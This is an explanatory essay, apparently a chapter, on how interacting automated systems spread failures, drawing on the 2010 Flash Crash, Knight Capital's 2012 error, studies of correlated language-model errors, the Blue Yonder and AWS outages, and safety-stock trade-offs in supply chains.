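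Other traders spread the fall beyond Chicago. In the minutes before the low point, investors who meant to hold their positions together sold about 30,000 more futures contracts than they bought. Kirilenko and colleagues found that most of these extra contracts went to traders who probably bought the cheap futures and sold the corresponding shares at the same time. This is a normal way to profit from a price gap between two markets, and it moved the selling pressure from futures to shares.

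The exchange's pause was automatic. Many traders leave instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level, and one such sale can trigger another. When the exchange's computer calculates that a chain of these orders would move the E-mini by more than six index points, it stops all trades for five seconds. Traders can still enter, change or cancel orders, and an auction then sets a new starting price. The futures fell 5.1 percent in the 13 minutes before the pause and rose 6.4 percent in the 23 minutes after it, according to a 2014 draft by Kirilenko and colleagues.

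Many shares kept falling after the futures had started to rise again. According to CME Group, which runs the Chicago exchange, the New York Stock Exchange had slowed its own trading in Procter & Gamble, 3M and Accenture, but orders went instead to other trading venues, where there may have been fewer buyers.

After the markets closed, the exchanges agreed to cancel trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at prices at least 60 percent away from the last price before 2:40, the SEC told Congress a few days later. They cancelled 20,761 trades in 326 securities, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clearly Erroneous Trades, Circuit Breakers, and Related Developments*. Under this cutoff, an investor who had sold a $40 share for $15 got it back, but one who had sold for $17 did not. The SEC later acknowledged that traders could not see how the exchanges had made this decision.

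### What is still in dispute about the Flash Crash

Chilton wrote that "there was no one culprit", and researchers still disagree about how much each participant mattered.

One dispute is about the fast traders' role in the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues compared, second by second, how these traders' holdings changed with the price, and found the same pattern during the crash as on the three days before. Shortly before the pause, the fast traders sold about 2,000 contracts that they had bought earlier, and the price fell further. In the 2014 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that the fast traders had not caused the crash but had made it worse by taking the last contracts available at each price ahead of slower traders. In the abstract of the 2017 version, they reported only that the fast traders' trading pattern did not change. These findings are compatible because a program that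 always sells when its holdings grow too large does little harm in a calm market but can do more when prices are falling.

The selling program's role is also less certain than the official report suggests. Nanex, a company that sells market data, argued that the program never placed orders that would trade at once. If so, it waited for buyers and pushed the price down less. Menkveld and Yueshen had better evidence, data from the seller itself, and found that half of its orders would trade at once. However, the regulators based part of their account on an early draft by Kirilenko and colleagues, so the report and that paper don't independently confirm each other.

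In April 2015, five years after the flash crash, the CFTC and the US Justice Department accused Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London, of "spoofing", which means misleading other traders about supply and demand by placing orders one intends to cancel. According to FIA (2015), a futures industry association, the authorities alleged that Sarao had used modified commercial software to create a large imbalance in E-mini orders and had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud, according to Fortune's *‘Flash Crash’ Trader Pleads Guilty to Fraud* (2016). He was sentenced to a year of home detention, and the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) said only that the bogus trades "may have contributed" to the crash.

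Sarao's guilty plea establishes that he spoofed, but it is poor evidence of how the spoofing affected prices. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, tested that effect using a millisecond-by-millisecond record of E-mini orders. In the hour before the crash, they found the imbalance the authorities described, but only at prices well away from the current one. On other days, imbalances that far from the current price had almost no relation to later price changes. They concluded that Sarao was very unlikely to have caused the crash, and that the large sale in a nervous market was enough to explain it. They couldn't rule out that some trading programs were checking for this kind of imbalance, because nobody outside the firms knows what those programs did.

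It is also uncertain what ended the crash. The official report attributes the recovery to the five-second pause. Aldrich and colleagues noticed that reports of some trades in a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 began to arrive late at about the time the crash began. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the system started to label the trades as late, and the recovery began immediately afterwards. Traders may have left the market because they no longer trusted its prices, and returned when the labels showed that some reports were late. The delays could equally have been a side effect of heavy trading, and Aldrich and colleagues call their observations preliminary.

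The best-supported explanation is a large sale in a thin market. The remaining dispute does not matter much for the study of interacting software, because all the explanations involve several programs that reacted to each other's trades. Even spoofing works only if other traders or their programs respond to the false orders. There is no sign that any of the programs did something its owner had not intended.

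### 1 August 2012: one missed server at Knight Capital

Knight Capital's software did do something its owner had not intended. Knight, a broker, handled about 10 percent of all trading in listed US shares. One of its programs, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones to send to the exchanges. The fullest account of its failure is the SEC's enforcement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

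The fault had been in SMARS for years. The program still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg used a counter to stop once it had bought or sold enough. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and did not check whether Power Peg still worked.

In July 2012, Knight prepared SMARS for a new service at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the signal that had once switched that function on. A technician copied the code to only seven of the program's eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written rule requiring a check.

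When the market opened on 1 August, the seven updated servers handled orders correctly. On the eighth, the signal started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it had no working counter to stop it. In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. This left it with about $3.5 billion of unwanted purchases in some stocks and about $3.15 billion of unwanted sales in others. Knight lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions.

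Knight had several chances to prevent this. From 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned an error with Power Peg. Knight had not designed the messages as alarms, and nobody acted on them. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to the router. The limit was therefore even weaker than a written instruction to an AI agent, which at least receives the instruction. Staff could see the account growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen did not display the limit.

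The attempted repair made the problem worse. Staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, so those servers began to run Power Peg too. All eight then had the same fault, a small-scale example of a common-cause failure.

This was still one firm's failure rather than an interaction between systems. The eighth server would have sent the same stream of orders even if every other trader had been a patient person working without software. Testing that server by itself would have revealed the fault, whereas the 9 percent rule of 2010 worked as designed and would have passed such a test. Repairing or disconnecting the router was also enough to end the trouble, but in August 2007 there was no faulty component to repair.

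In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10 percent while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. Some traders got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and others got better ones. But the SEC describes no chain reaction in which other firms' programs spread the error, and Knight bore most of the cost. It came close to bankruptcy and later paid a $12 million fine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). One firm's mistake can still become systemic if enough others depend on that firm, and Knight's collapse would have affected many more people because so many brokers sent their orders through it.

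Knight had another warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million on Monday morning. Knight fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders too.

### How far the comparison with supply chains holds

Speed is the most obvious difference between these markets and a milk supply chain. The E-mini fell for 13 minutes, and Knight's router ran for 45. A supermarket's program might order once a day, so someone would have hours to notice that an order for 150 cartons has become one for 150,000. The dairy could also phone to check, which would probably stop a fault like Knight's before any milk moved.

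Extra time might not have prevented the losses of August 2007. They built up over four days while experienced managers watched, and the funds kept selling. A fund that waited to find out what was wrong could have lost more money or broken its agreements with lenders. A buyer of memory chips who suspects that rivals are placing double orders has the same problem, because waiting means getting fewer chips. Extra time helps only if a firm can wait without serious harm and someone is paying attention, as Knight's 97 e-mails show.

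Delay gives people time to correct a mistake, but it also lets the mistake grow before they can see it. A trader can see within a second that the price is falling. In Sterman's Beer Game, the factory player found out weeks later that the factory had brewed too much, and by then the surplus was already on its way.

A financial trade is easier to undo than a delivery. The exchanges could cancel 20,761 trades because a trade in shares is mostly an entry in a record. Much of the money that some traders lost went to other traders. The companies whose shares collapsed on 6 May had the same factories and customers afterwards, and Aldrich and colleagues point out that someone who looked only at the day's opening and closing prices would have noticed nothing. Kirilenko and colleagues judged in their 2014 draft that such crashes probably have little effect on how well markets allocate resources.

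Suppose instead that a software error causes ten supermarket chains to order no milk on a Tuesday. Farms have to pour milk away, and shoppers who need it that day go without. Correcting the orders on Wednesday does not recover the lost milk, and nobody gained what the farms lost. Ordering too much does less harm if the goods keep. A chain that has bought too many tinned tomatoes can sell them over the following months, though it has to pay for some storage and will order less from the cannery.

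Supply chains are also harder to halt. The pause in E-mini trading affected every trader at once because the contract trades on a single exchange, and five seconds without trading did almost no harm. Procter & Gamble shares traded in many places, so slowing trading in one sent orders to the others. (US exchanges have since adopted common halts for individual shares.) Food supply looks more like the market for those shares. If one dairy stops accepting orders, the supermarkets' programs may turn to other dairies that have even less to spare. No one has the power to pause all the programs, and a pause of any significant length would empty shelves because people would keep buying food. A single firm can switch off its own program and repeat last week's order, which would work well enough for a few days in normal conditions.

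Physical limits protect supply chains from some failures that can occur in trading. A trading program can sell shares it doesn't own, and fast traders can pass one contract around many times in a minute, but a carton of milk moves only as fast as a truck, and no software error can make a dairy ship more than it has. These limits apply to goods but not to orders, so they don't prevent duplicate orders like those that memory chip makers suspect.

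The same limits slow the recovery. The E-mini regained its losses in 23 minutes because buyers only had to change their minds. If a cannery loses a week of production, has 5 percent spare capacity and still has to deliver everything its customers ordered, it needs 20 weeks to catch up:

weeks to catch up = weeks of output lost ÷ spare capacity as a share of normal output

With 2 percent spare capacity, it would need almost a year. A supply chain disturbance can therefore do more lasting damage than the Flash Crash even if it is less violent.

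One lesson of the Flash Crash applies fairly directly to logistics. The fast traders seemed to provide a deep market because they traded so much, but they held too little to absorb a large order and could only pass it along. A wholesaler that turns over its stock every day is in a similar position. Its sales figures show how much it normally handles but reveal little about how large a surge or interruption it could cover.

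The quality of the records may be the most troubling difference. Kirilenko and colleagues had the account, price, size and second of every E-mini trade, and Aldrich and colleagues had orders to the millisecond. But researchers still disagree about the cause, partly because none of them could see the trading programs' instructions. Kirilenko and colleagues wrote in 2014 that the CFTC had cut off academic researchers' access to the data after their first results came out.

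Thousands of companies keep records of food orders, in different formats, and outsiders would have to request them from each firm separately. AI agents could make an investigation even harder. Once regulators had found the selling program of 2010, they could explain its behavior with a single rule that anyone could read, but an AI agent has no such rule. The text the agent produced before each order could help if the firm kept it, though that text may not reflect what determined the order.

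In this respect, supply chains most resemble the hedge funds of August 2007. Each fund knew its own positions but could only guess how many others held the same ones, and a supermarket today knows just as little about how closely its rivals' ordering programs resemble its own. The evidence for the 2007 case is the weakest of the three, because Khandani and Lo could not get the funds' real portfolios and had to infer the forced selling from simulated ones.

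## Shared models, data and software suppliers

Supermarkets can't compare their ordering programs, but simple arithmetic shows how much a resemblance between those programs would matter to a dairy that supplies all of them. Suppose *n* firms forecast demand, each firm's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two firms have correlation ρ. At ρ = 0 one firm's error reveals nothing about another's, and at ρ = 1 they move in step. Adding up the *n* variances and the *n*(*n* − 1) covariances and dividing by *n*² gives

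variance of the average error = σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Only the term after the plus sign shrinks as *n* grows. With 100 firms and σ = 10 cartons, the standard deviation of the average error is 1 carton when ρ = 0 and about 5.5 when ρ = 0.3. With 10,000 firms it falls to 0.1 when ρ = 0 but stays at about 5.5 when ρ = 0.3. At ρ = 0.3, averaging 100 forecasts reduces the error only about as much as averaging three independent ones. However many firms there are, averaging their forecasts can't reduce the error more than averaging 1/ρ independent forecasts would.

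Firms' errors can be correlated for several reasons. The firms may use the same or very similar models, which researchers call algorithmic monoculture. They may use different models with the same data, such as one weather forecast. Or an unexpected event, such as a heat wave, may surprise them all, even if they make their forecasts by hand. A high correlation is therefore not enough to show that software caused the errors.

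### How a better algorithm can leave everyone worse off

A shared model can do harm even when nothing unusual happens. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. The firms choose in random order, and each hires its highest-ranked remaining candidate. A firm can rank candidates with its own evaluator or rent a more accurate algorithm, but if both rent the algorithm, they get the same ranking.

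The same reasoning applies to choosing a carrier. In an invented example, two grocers each need one truck, and three carriers have one each. The best carrier is worth $600 to either grocer, the next $300 and the worst nothing. A grocer's own buyer ranks the carriers correctly half the time and otherwise in random order. The rented software ranks them correctly 53 percent of the time.

| A grocer's average gain | Rival uses its own buyer | Rival uses the software |
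|---|---|---|
| Uses its own buyer | $381 | $379 |
| Uses the software | $388 | $380 |

Each grocer does better by renting the software whatever its rival does, so both rent it, and each gains $380 instead of the $381 it would gain if both ranked carriers independently. The loss falls on whichever grocer chooses second. If the first overlooks the best carrier, the second might still find it with its own ranking, but a shared list would lead it to overlook that carrier too.

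Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this trap arises at some level of accuracy whenever two conditions hold. One is that when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, a ranking's first choice is still better on average than its second choice. The other is that the firm that chooses second does better when the first firm used a less accurate ranking.

The theorem guarantees that a harmful level of accuracy exists, but not that real algorithms have it. In the example, the trap exists only if the software's accuracy is between about 52.6 and 54.2 percent. At 60 percent, both grocers gain $390. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) set an upper limit on how much value such a hiring market can lose, and concluded that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. The possibility that many firms make the same large mistake at once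 is a stronger reason for concern than average losses of this kind.

### How often different language models make the same mistake

Renting different models helps firms only if the models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this with two large sets of multiple-choice answers. In one set, covering 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. In the other, covering 349 models, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance.

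More recent work has measured the correlation itself. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested leading models from competing companies on judging which of two answers was better. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 15 leading models on a mix of questions.

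| Study | Average correlation of errors | Most independent models they could be worth (1/ρ) |
|---|---|---|
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 0.77 | 1.3 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* | 0.46 | 2.2 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 0.42 | 2.4 |

Some of this correlation arises because certain questions are hard for everyone. But human forecasters also face hard questions, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* cites research that found their errors typically correlate at only 0.1 to 0.3.

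Better models may make the problem worse. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models share more of their mistakes, even when different companies built them. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 64 stock-trading scenarios and removed the part of each decision that responded to the gap between a share's price and its true value. The remaining parts were more alike in pairs of more capable models, and whether the same company had built both models made no significant difference. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of weaker open-weight models. A group of firms could therefore make their errors more independent by using a mix of strong and weak models, but each firm has little reason to choose a weak one.

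Average correlations also understate how often all the models fail at once. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, a standard statistical model used the average correlation to predict that all 15 language models would be wrong on about 0.1 percent of the questions. They were all wrong on 3.3 percent, or 16 of 480, and the gap persisted when only one model from each provider was included. Estimates of systemic risk that rely on an average correlation are therefore likely to be too low.

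Taking a majority vote among models doesn't correct errors that most of them share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the models that were wrong usually gave the same wrong answer.

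The overlap varies with the task and the models. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude's and Gemini's errors across 62 tasks, but an average of 0.90 among a group of other models. Most of these tests used questions with known answers, and none involved order quantities, so their figures can't be used directly in the dairy's formula.

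The closest evidence from logistics comes from a simulated freight market in *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026). Each day for 30 days, 50 AI agents each arranged one load with one of 20 carriers. Each agent ranked its top three carriers, and its load went to the highest-ranked one with room. On the first day, up to 38 of the 50 agents chose the same carrier, although even the largest carrier could handle only about four average loads. When the set of carriers was the same, the carrier most often ranked first was also the same for agents built on GPT, Claude and Gemini.

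The crowding then eased, because the popular carrier raised its price and the agents tried cheaper newcomers. Splitting the shippers among the three AI vendors had no clearly detectable effect. Showing the agents each carrier's remaining capacity cut concentration by a third, because they could see that the popular carrier was full. A fixed scoring formula also sent many shippers to the same carrier, so this kind of crowding can arise without a language model if many firms judge the same carriers by the same criteria.

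### Shared outages at Blue Yonder and Amazon

In all these examples the software works and gives many firms similar answers. In a shared outage, the firms get no answers. They can notice this more easily than a shared bad decision, and can respond by switching to a backup or to paper. That works for some jobs but not others, as an attack on one software supplier showed in 2024.

On 21 November that year, a ransomware attack on Blue Yonder, the supply-chain software company that now sells AI agents to retailers, disrupted the systems it hosted for its customers. According to ITPro's *Blue Yonder ransomware attack disrupts grocery, retail, and hospitality firms*, the company had more than 3,000 customers, including the British supermarket chains Tesco, Sainsbury's, Morrisons and Asda, and its products used machine learning to model demand and adjust stock.

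The attack disrupted the software that Morrisons and Sainsbury's used to manage warehouses for fresh food. Morrisons switched to a backup process, but some of its suppliers said they couldn't make deliveries, according to ASIS International's *Starbucks, Grocers Revert to Manual Processes After Ransomware Attack*. RetailDetail reported empty shelves in some stores and said the outage also affected the Dutch chains Hema and Jumbo.

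Starbucks coped better, although about 11,000 of its North American stores lost the system that scheduled staff and recorded their hours. Managers worked out hours and pay by hand (Heinzl, 2024, *Starbucks is using pens and paper to track pay after vendor hack*). Starbucks said that it could still serve customers normally and that it was able to process payroll again by the following Tuesday (ABC News, *Ransomware attack on software supplier disrupts operations for Starbucks and other retailers*). A manager can write down a barista's shift and correct the pay later, but a warehouse that handles thousands of crates of lettuce a day has less time to catch up before the lettuce spoils.

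This one attack disrupted competing supermarkets on the same day, although no forecasting or ordering model made a mistake. A group called Termite later claimed responsibility. The attackers disabled ordinary computer systems, and they could have done the same to a company that sold no AI.

The October 2025 failure at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power, did not start with an attack. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to the automation that manages entries in the domain name system, the internet's address book, for DynamoDB, a database where many AWS services store their records. One program draws up lists of working addresses, and another publishes them. AWS runs three copies of the second program so that the failure of one does no harm.

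Late on 19 October, one copy of the automation fell far behind while publishing an old list. Meanwhile, a second copy published a newer list and began to delete outdated ones. The slow copy had checked that its list was the newest only at the start, so it overwrote the new list with the old one. The second copy's cleanup then deleted the old list, even though it was now the live one. This left DynamoDB without an address in AWS's Northern Virginia region, and the automation could not repair the entry. Each copy had followed its instructions, but running more than one, as a precaution against a copy failing, had made this conflict possible.

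Engineers restored the addresses by hand in just over two and a half hours, but the disruption continued for another 12. While DynamoDB was unreachable, AWS's servers had lost their registration with the program that assigns work to them. So many then tried to register again that their attempts timed out and rejoined the queue. The program made no progress until engineers limited the incoming work and restarted parts of the program. Later, an overloaded monitoring system took healthy equipment out of service. The outage had set off these other failures, which needed separate repairs, although repairing a common cause is often enough to end a disruption.

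ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025) lists Slack, Atlassian and Snapchat among the services affected. AWS did not report how the outage affected grocers or carriers, and the faulty automation was not AI. The outage is relevant to logistics because two vendors of ordering software can look independent while renting computers from the same AWS region. Using another region does not always protect them. For about an hour and a half, customers worldwide could not use a common method of signing in to one AWS database service, because the service checked their details in Virginia.

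### How concentrated the suppliers are

Public data on concentration among suppliers of planning software is scarce. After the 2024 attack, the security news site GBHackers reported that Blue Yonder served 76 of the top 100 global retailers, 64 of the top 100 consumer product companies and 46 of the top 100 manufacturers. These figures appear to come from the company's own marketing. They also count a retailer that uses Blue Yonder only to schedule staff the same as one that uses it to order every product. They do not measure Blue Yonder's market share, because its customers may also buy from its competitors.

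Better figures exist for the AI models on which newer ordering agents run. According to figures compiled in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026), one provider accounted for 80.5 percent of chatbot use worldwide in September 2026, and three providers took 88 percent of companies' spending on model access in late 2025. Neither figure covers logistics separately. A useful measure of systemic risk would show how many competing firms rely on one supplier for the same task and how long each could manage without it. Governments have begun to designate critical suppliers in some sectors, but they would need this information for planning software too.

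### What two models of financial markets predict

Financial regulators have paid more attention to shared AI than food or freight regulators have. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (Meng and Chen, 2026) reports that the Bank of England, the European Central Bank, the International Monetary Fund and the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, have all identified convergence among AI systems as a possible danger.

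Meng and Chen estimate that AI adoption makes extreme losses in financial markets 18 to 54 percent larger. The estimate comes from this formula:

amplification = 1 ÷ (1 − r), where r = φρβ ÷ λ′

Here φ is the share of institutions that use AI, which the paper puts at 0.70, and ρ is the correlation of those systems' signals, which it puts at 0.60. The term β, which it puts at 0.28, measures how far a wrong price changes a company's real value, for example by raising its borrowing costs. The last term, λ′, is how much a trade moves the price. The paper estimates *r* at 0.15 to 0.35, which gives an amplification of 1.18 to 1.54. If prices had no effect on real values, β would be zero, and AI systems that erred together would still make prices more volatile but would not amplify extreme losses in this way.

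The 18 to 54 percent figure therefore comes from a model, and nobody has observed it in a crash. Meng and Chen acknowledge that their estimate of β may partly reflect investors learning from prices. To test whether AI makes investors more alike, they used 99.5 million holdings reported by US investment managers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity of two managers' portfolios rose from 0.089 before late 2016 to 0.100 afterwards. The increase is small, and the growth of index funds or a few giant companies could have contributed to it, although Meng and Chen ran several tests to rule out such explanations.

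The formula is also puzzling because it divides by λ′, so the amplification grows when each trade moves the price less. Yet in the forced sales by hedge funds in 2007, a larger price impact made the spiral worse. Meng and Chen describe a falling λ′ as a loss of market depth, but a market is normally called deep when trades barely move the price. Their estimate is best read as an illustration of how shared signals and feedback could multiply each other.

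Kohli, by contrast, finds that AI advisers' views would remain much alike even in a market with many equal providers. The study simulated clients whose AI advisers trade 20 large US stocks, using real returns from 1990 to 2022. Each adviser forms a view of the stocks and adjusts the client's portfolio to match. An automatic risk check then sells part of the portfolio if the market becomes too volatile or the client has lost more than 15 percent, though not every client has both rules. At the concentration of today's chatbot market, the advisers' views are equivalent to those of only about two independent investors. With countless equal providers, that number would rise to only 3.5, because the models have so much in common.

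Yet Kohli found that concentration did not make sales across the whole market worse. An adviser that likes one stock usually sells another to buy it, so shared views mainly crowd clients into the same few stocks. Market-wide selling came mainly from the risk checks, which reduced many clients' holdings across all stocks at the same time. In the simulation, only changes to the automatic rules reduced it:

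| Change | Effect on the worst 1 percent of five-day price falls caused by the advisers |
|---|---|
| Ten equal AI providers | No measurable change |
| Random variation added to each adviser's views | Up to 12 percent worse |
| Trades spread over five days | 24 percent smaller |
| A cap on the advisers' total trading on extreme days | 27 to 59 percent smaller |
| Different risk-check settings for different clients | 52 percent smaller |
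| Five-day trading, different settings and a moderate cap | 63 percent smaller |

Varying the settings worked best against sales triggered by volatility, and slower trading worked best against sales triggered by a client's losses. However, one way of slowing trading, a limit on trading speed, made the market less stable in Meng and Chen's simulation, because fast traders withdrew and slower ones did not replace them.

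Having several providers did help when false information reached only one of them. It lowered prices by 1.05 percent when it reached only the dominant provider's advisers, compared with 0.19 percent when it reached one of ten equal providers. When it reached every provider, prices fell by a little over 1.2 percent whether the market had one dominant provider or ten equal ones, so using different models offers little protection against bad data that all of them use.

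Kohli's results support the claim about crowding less strongly than the claim about market-wide selling. Switching to ten equal providers reduced crowding in individual stocks by only 1 to 5 percent, while tailoring the advice more closely to each client reduced it by 10 to 15 percent. The simulated advisers also follow fixed rules instead of running on language models, and the simulation includes no traders who buy when prices fall too far.

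The distinction between crowding and market-wide selling is still useful for logistics. Choosing one carrier over another resembles moving money between stocks, and the freight agents crowded this way. Raising every stock target after a typhoon warning is more like the risk checks, because total orders jump at once. If Kohli's result carries over, varying the rules for adding safety stock would help more than varying the models, because ten chains with ten different models could still overwhelm a dairy if they all used the same rule.

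### When sharing a model is the safer choice

Firms that use the same software may still behave differently. A discount chain that tolerates empty shelves sets lower stock targets than a premium chain, and each trains its forecasts on its own sales. Company accounts up to 2008, studied by Bray and Mendelson, also suggest that firms' surprises largely offset each other, so ρ may be low even where many firms buy from one vendor.

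A shared model can also reduce the average error, if it improves each firm's forecast enough to outweigh the added correlation. In the example with 100 firms, each firm's error had a standard deviation (σ) of 10 cartons and the correlation between errors (ρ) was 0.3, so the average error had a standard deviation of about 5.5 cartons. If all the firms adopt one model and ρ rises to 0.6, the dairy is better off only if σ falls below about 7.1, a cut of at least 29 percent. If the firms' errors had been independent to begin with, σ would have to fall below about 1.3, which no forecasting model is likely to achieve. Sharing a model is therefore more likely to help where firms already make similar mistakes.

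Ross and colleagues found both outcomes in a simulated stock market. When AI traders received accurate information, prices stayed closer to a share's true value as these traders made up more of the market. The researchers then gave every trader commentary claiming that the displayed value was 25 to 30 percent too high. In a market with only AI traders, prices strayed five to seven times as far from the true value as they did with traders who bought and sold at random.

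Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, defend sharing more generally, though Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper on its dangers. They argue that one system could combine the algorithms that separate firms would have used and perform at least as well, often better. They add that a single system can make discrimination easier to detect, but they are unsure whether combining the algorithms is practical. Competing supermarkets would have to contribute their forecasting models, and an outage of the combined system would affect all of them at once.

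Their main example is hiring, where the number of jobs stays the same whichever algorithm the firms use. If every employer overlooks a good candidate, someone else gets the job. The total amount of milk ordered, however, depends on the programs the chains use. If every chain's program fails to account for a holiday, the dairy produces too little for everyone, and no other firm's gain makes up for the loss.

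The people who choose the software also find it hard to weigh these effects. A chain can estimate σ from its own forecasts and sales, but to estimate ρ it also needs its rivals' forecast errors. It will tend to buy the more accurate model whether or not that makes total orders steadier for the dairy.

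## Thin stocks and the spread of shortages between firms

A chain that buys a more accurate forecasting model can keep less spare stock. That saves money every week but leaves less protection against events the model did not predict. When the chain runs out, firms that made no mistake can run short too.

### How a better forecast shrinks safety stock

Safety stock is what a firm holds on top of expected demand to cover forecast errors. The right amount depends on what shortages and leftovers cost. Suppose a store loses 95 cents each time a customer wants a tin of tomatoes and finds none, and pays 5 cents to store each tin left over at the end of the week. Its costs are lowest when it has enough tins in this share of weeks:

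service level = cost of a missing tin ÷ (cost of a missing tin + cost of a leftover tin)

That comes to 95 percent. If forecast errors follow a bell curve, demand exceeds the forecast by more than 1.645 standard deviations in 5 percent of weeks, so the store needs

safety stock = 1.645 × standard deviation of the forecast error

where the error covers the whole time until the next delivery. Now suppose new software halves the standard deviation from 20 tins to 10.

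| | Old forecast | New forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Safety stock | 33 tins | 16 tins |
| Average unmet demand in an ordinary week | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Unmet demand when sales would exceed the forecast by 40 | 7 | 24 |

In ordinary weeks, the new software halves the store's safety stock and also reduces the number of tins customers go without. But if a rival store closes and demand jumps 40 tins above the forecast, customers go without 24 tins, compared with 7 before the new software.

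If such a week comes once in five years, a tin that sells only in that week sits on the shelf for the other 259, at a cost of about $13. Stocking it makes sense for the store only if missing the sale would cost it more than $13. This calculation includes only the store's own losses, but a shortage can also harm the customer. When a chipmaker runs out of a cheap chip, it loses the profit on that chip, while the carmaker that needed it can't finish a car.

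In *Spread Too Thin*, Ortiz (2023) measured this trade-off for just-in-time production, in which firms hold little stock and place small, frequent orders. The practice long predates modern AI. In a sample of about 2,500 listed US manufacturers from 1971 to 2019, Ortiz identified about 185 that had adopted it. After adoption, a firm's stock fell by about 13 percent relative to its sales, and its sales rose by 9 percent. Adopters' sales growth was also 17 percent less volatile than other firms'. But when bad weather hit a supplier's home area, adopters' sales fell 8.6 percent further than those of the supplier's other customers, although a less strict comparison found no clear difference.

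These results don't prove that lean stocks caused the gains, because well-run firms may be more likely to keep lean stocks. Ortiz therefore also built an economic model to compare an economy like that of 1990–2019 with one like that of the 1970s and 1980s, when fewer firms ran lean. In normal times, profits were 8.8 percent higher in the leaner economy. In a supply disruption on the scale of early COVID-19, its output fell more than twice as far as the other economy's.

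### Tuning a system for expected shocks

Carlson and Doyle (1998) generalized the trade-off in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*. They use the phrase for systems that cope very well with the disturbances their designers planned for but are fragile to design flaws and surprises. Their example is a forest on a grid of 32 by 32 squares, each of which holds a tree or is bare. If a spark hits a tree, the fire burns every tree connected to it. A forester who knows where sparks usually land can leave lines of bare squares as firebreaks. In their simulations, a program that planted each tree where it added most to the expected yield could keep trees on more than 90 percent of the squares after an average spark.

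The best design puts many firebreaks where sparks are common and few where they are rare. In an invented example, a forest has 400 trees in the west and 400 in the east, and 95 percent of sparks land in the west. The forester has enough firebreaks to divide the forest into ten blocks. The average fire is smallest with eight blocks of 50 trees in the west and two blocks of 200 in the east. It then burns 57.5 trees, compared with 80 if each side has five blocks. But if sparks start to land evenly on both sides, the average fire burns 125 trees in the tuned forest and still burns 80 in the evenly divided one.

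An ordering program with a fixed budget for safety stock moves stock toward products whose sales are hard to forecast and away from those with steady sales. The total may not change, but a sudden rush on a steady seller then empties the shelf sooner.

Carlson and Doyle point out that engineers often deal with this by accepting less than peak performance. The store with the better forecast could keep 25 tins instead of 16. It would still hold about a quarter less safety stock than before, and in the bad week it would be 15 tins short instead of 24.

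The forest is only an analogy for a supply chain, and Carlson and Doyle call their model "at best remotely connected with forest management". The model shows that optimizing a system for known risks can make it fragile to other risks, but we can't use it to measure how fragile any real company is.

### How a shortage travels

A firm with four days of stock can absorb a delivery that is three days late. A firm with one day of stock ships its own goods two days late, and its customers then have the same problem. *The Self-Organized Criticality Paradigm in Economics & Finance* (2024) describes a model of such delays, which also fits trains and planes that wait for one another:

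a firm's delay = longest delay among its suppliers − its buffer (or zero, if the buffer is longer) + any new delay of its own

Delays die out when buffers are above a critical size, but build up without limit across the whole system when buffers are below it. If every firm has a single supplier, the critical size equals the average new delay. It is larger if firms have several suppliers, because each firm has to wait for the slowest one. A manager who cuts stock by a day knows how much the cut saves, but not how close the whole network is to the critical size.

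The shape of the supply network also affects shortages. *Critical demand in a stochastic model of flows in supply networks* (2025) simulates firms whose production capacity varies at random and recommends broad, short supply chains over long, narrow ones.

The best evidence that shortages spread between firms comes from the earthquake and tsunami that struck northeast Japan on 11 March 2011. In *Supply Chain Disruptions*, Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020) used a credit agency's records of which firms bought from which. They had sales figures for about 750,000 firms, about 21,000 of them headquartered in the disaster area. They compared firms that had trading links to that area to firms further away in the network.

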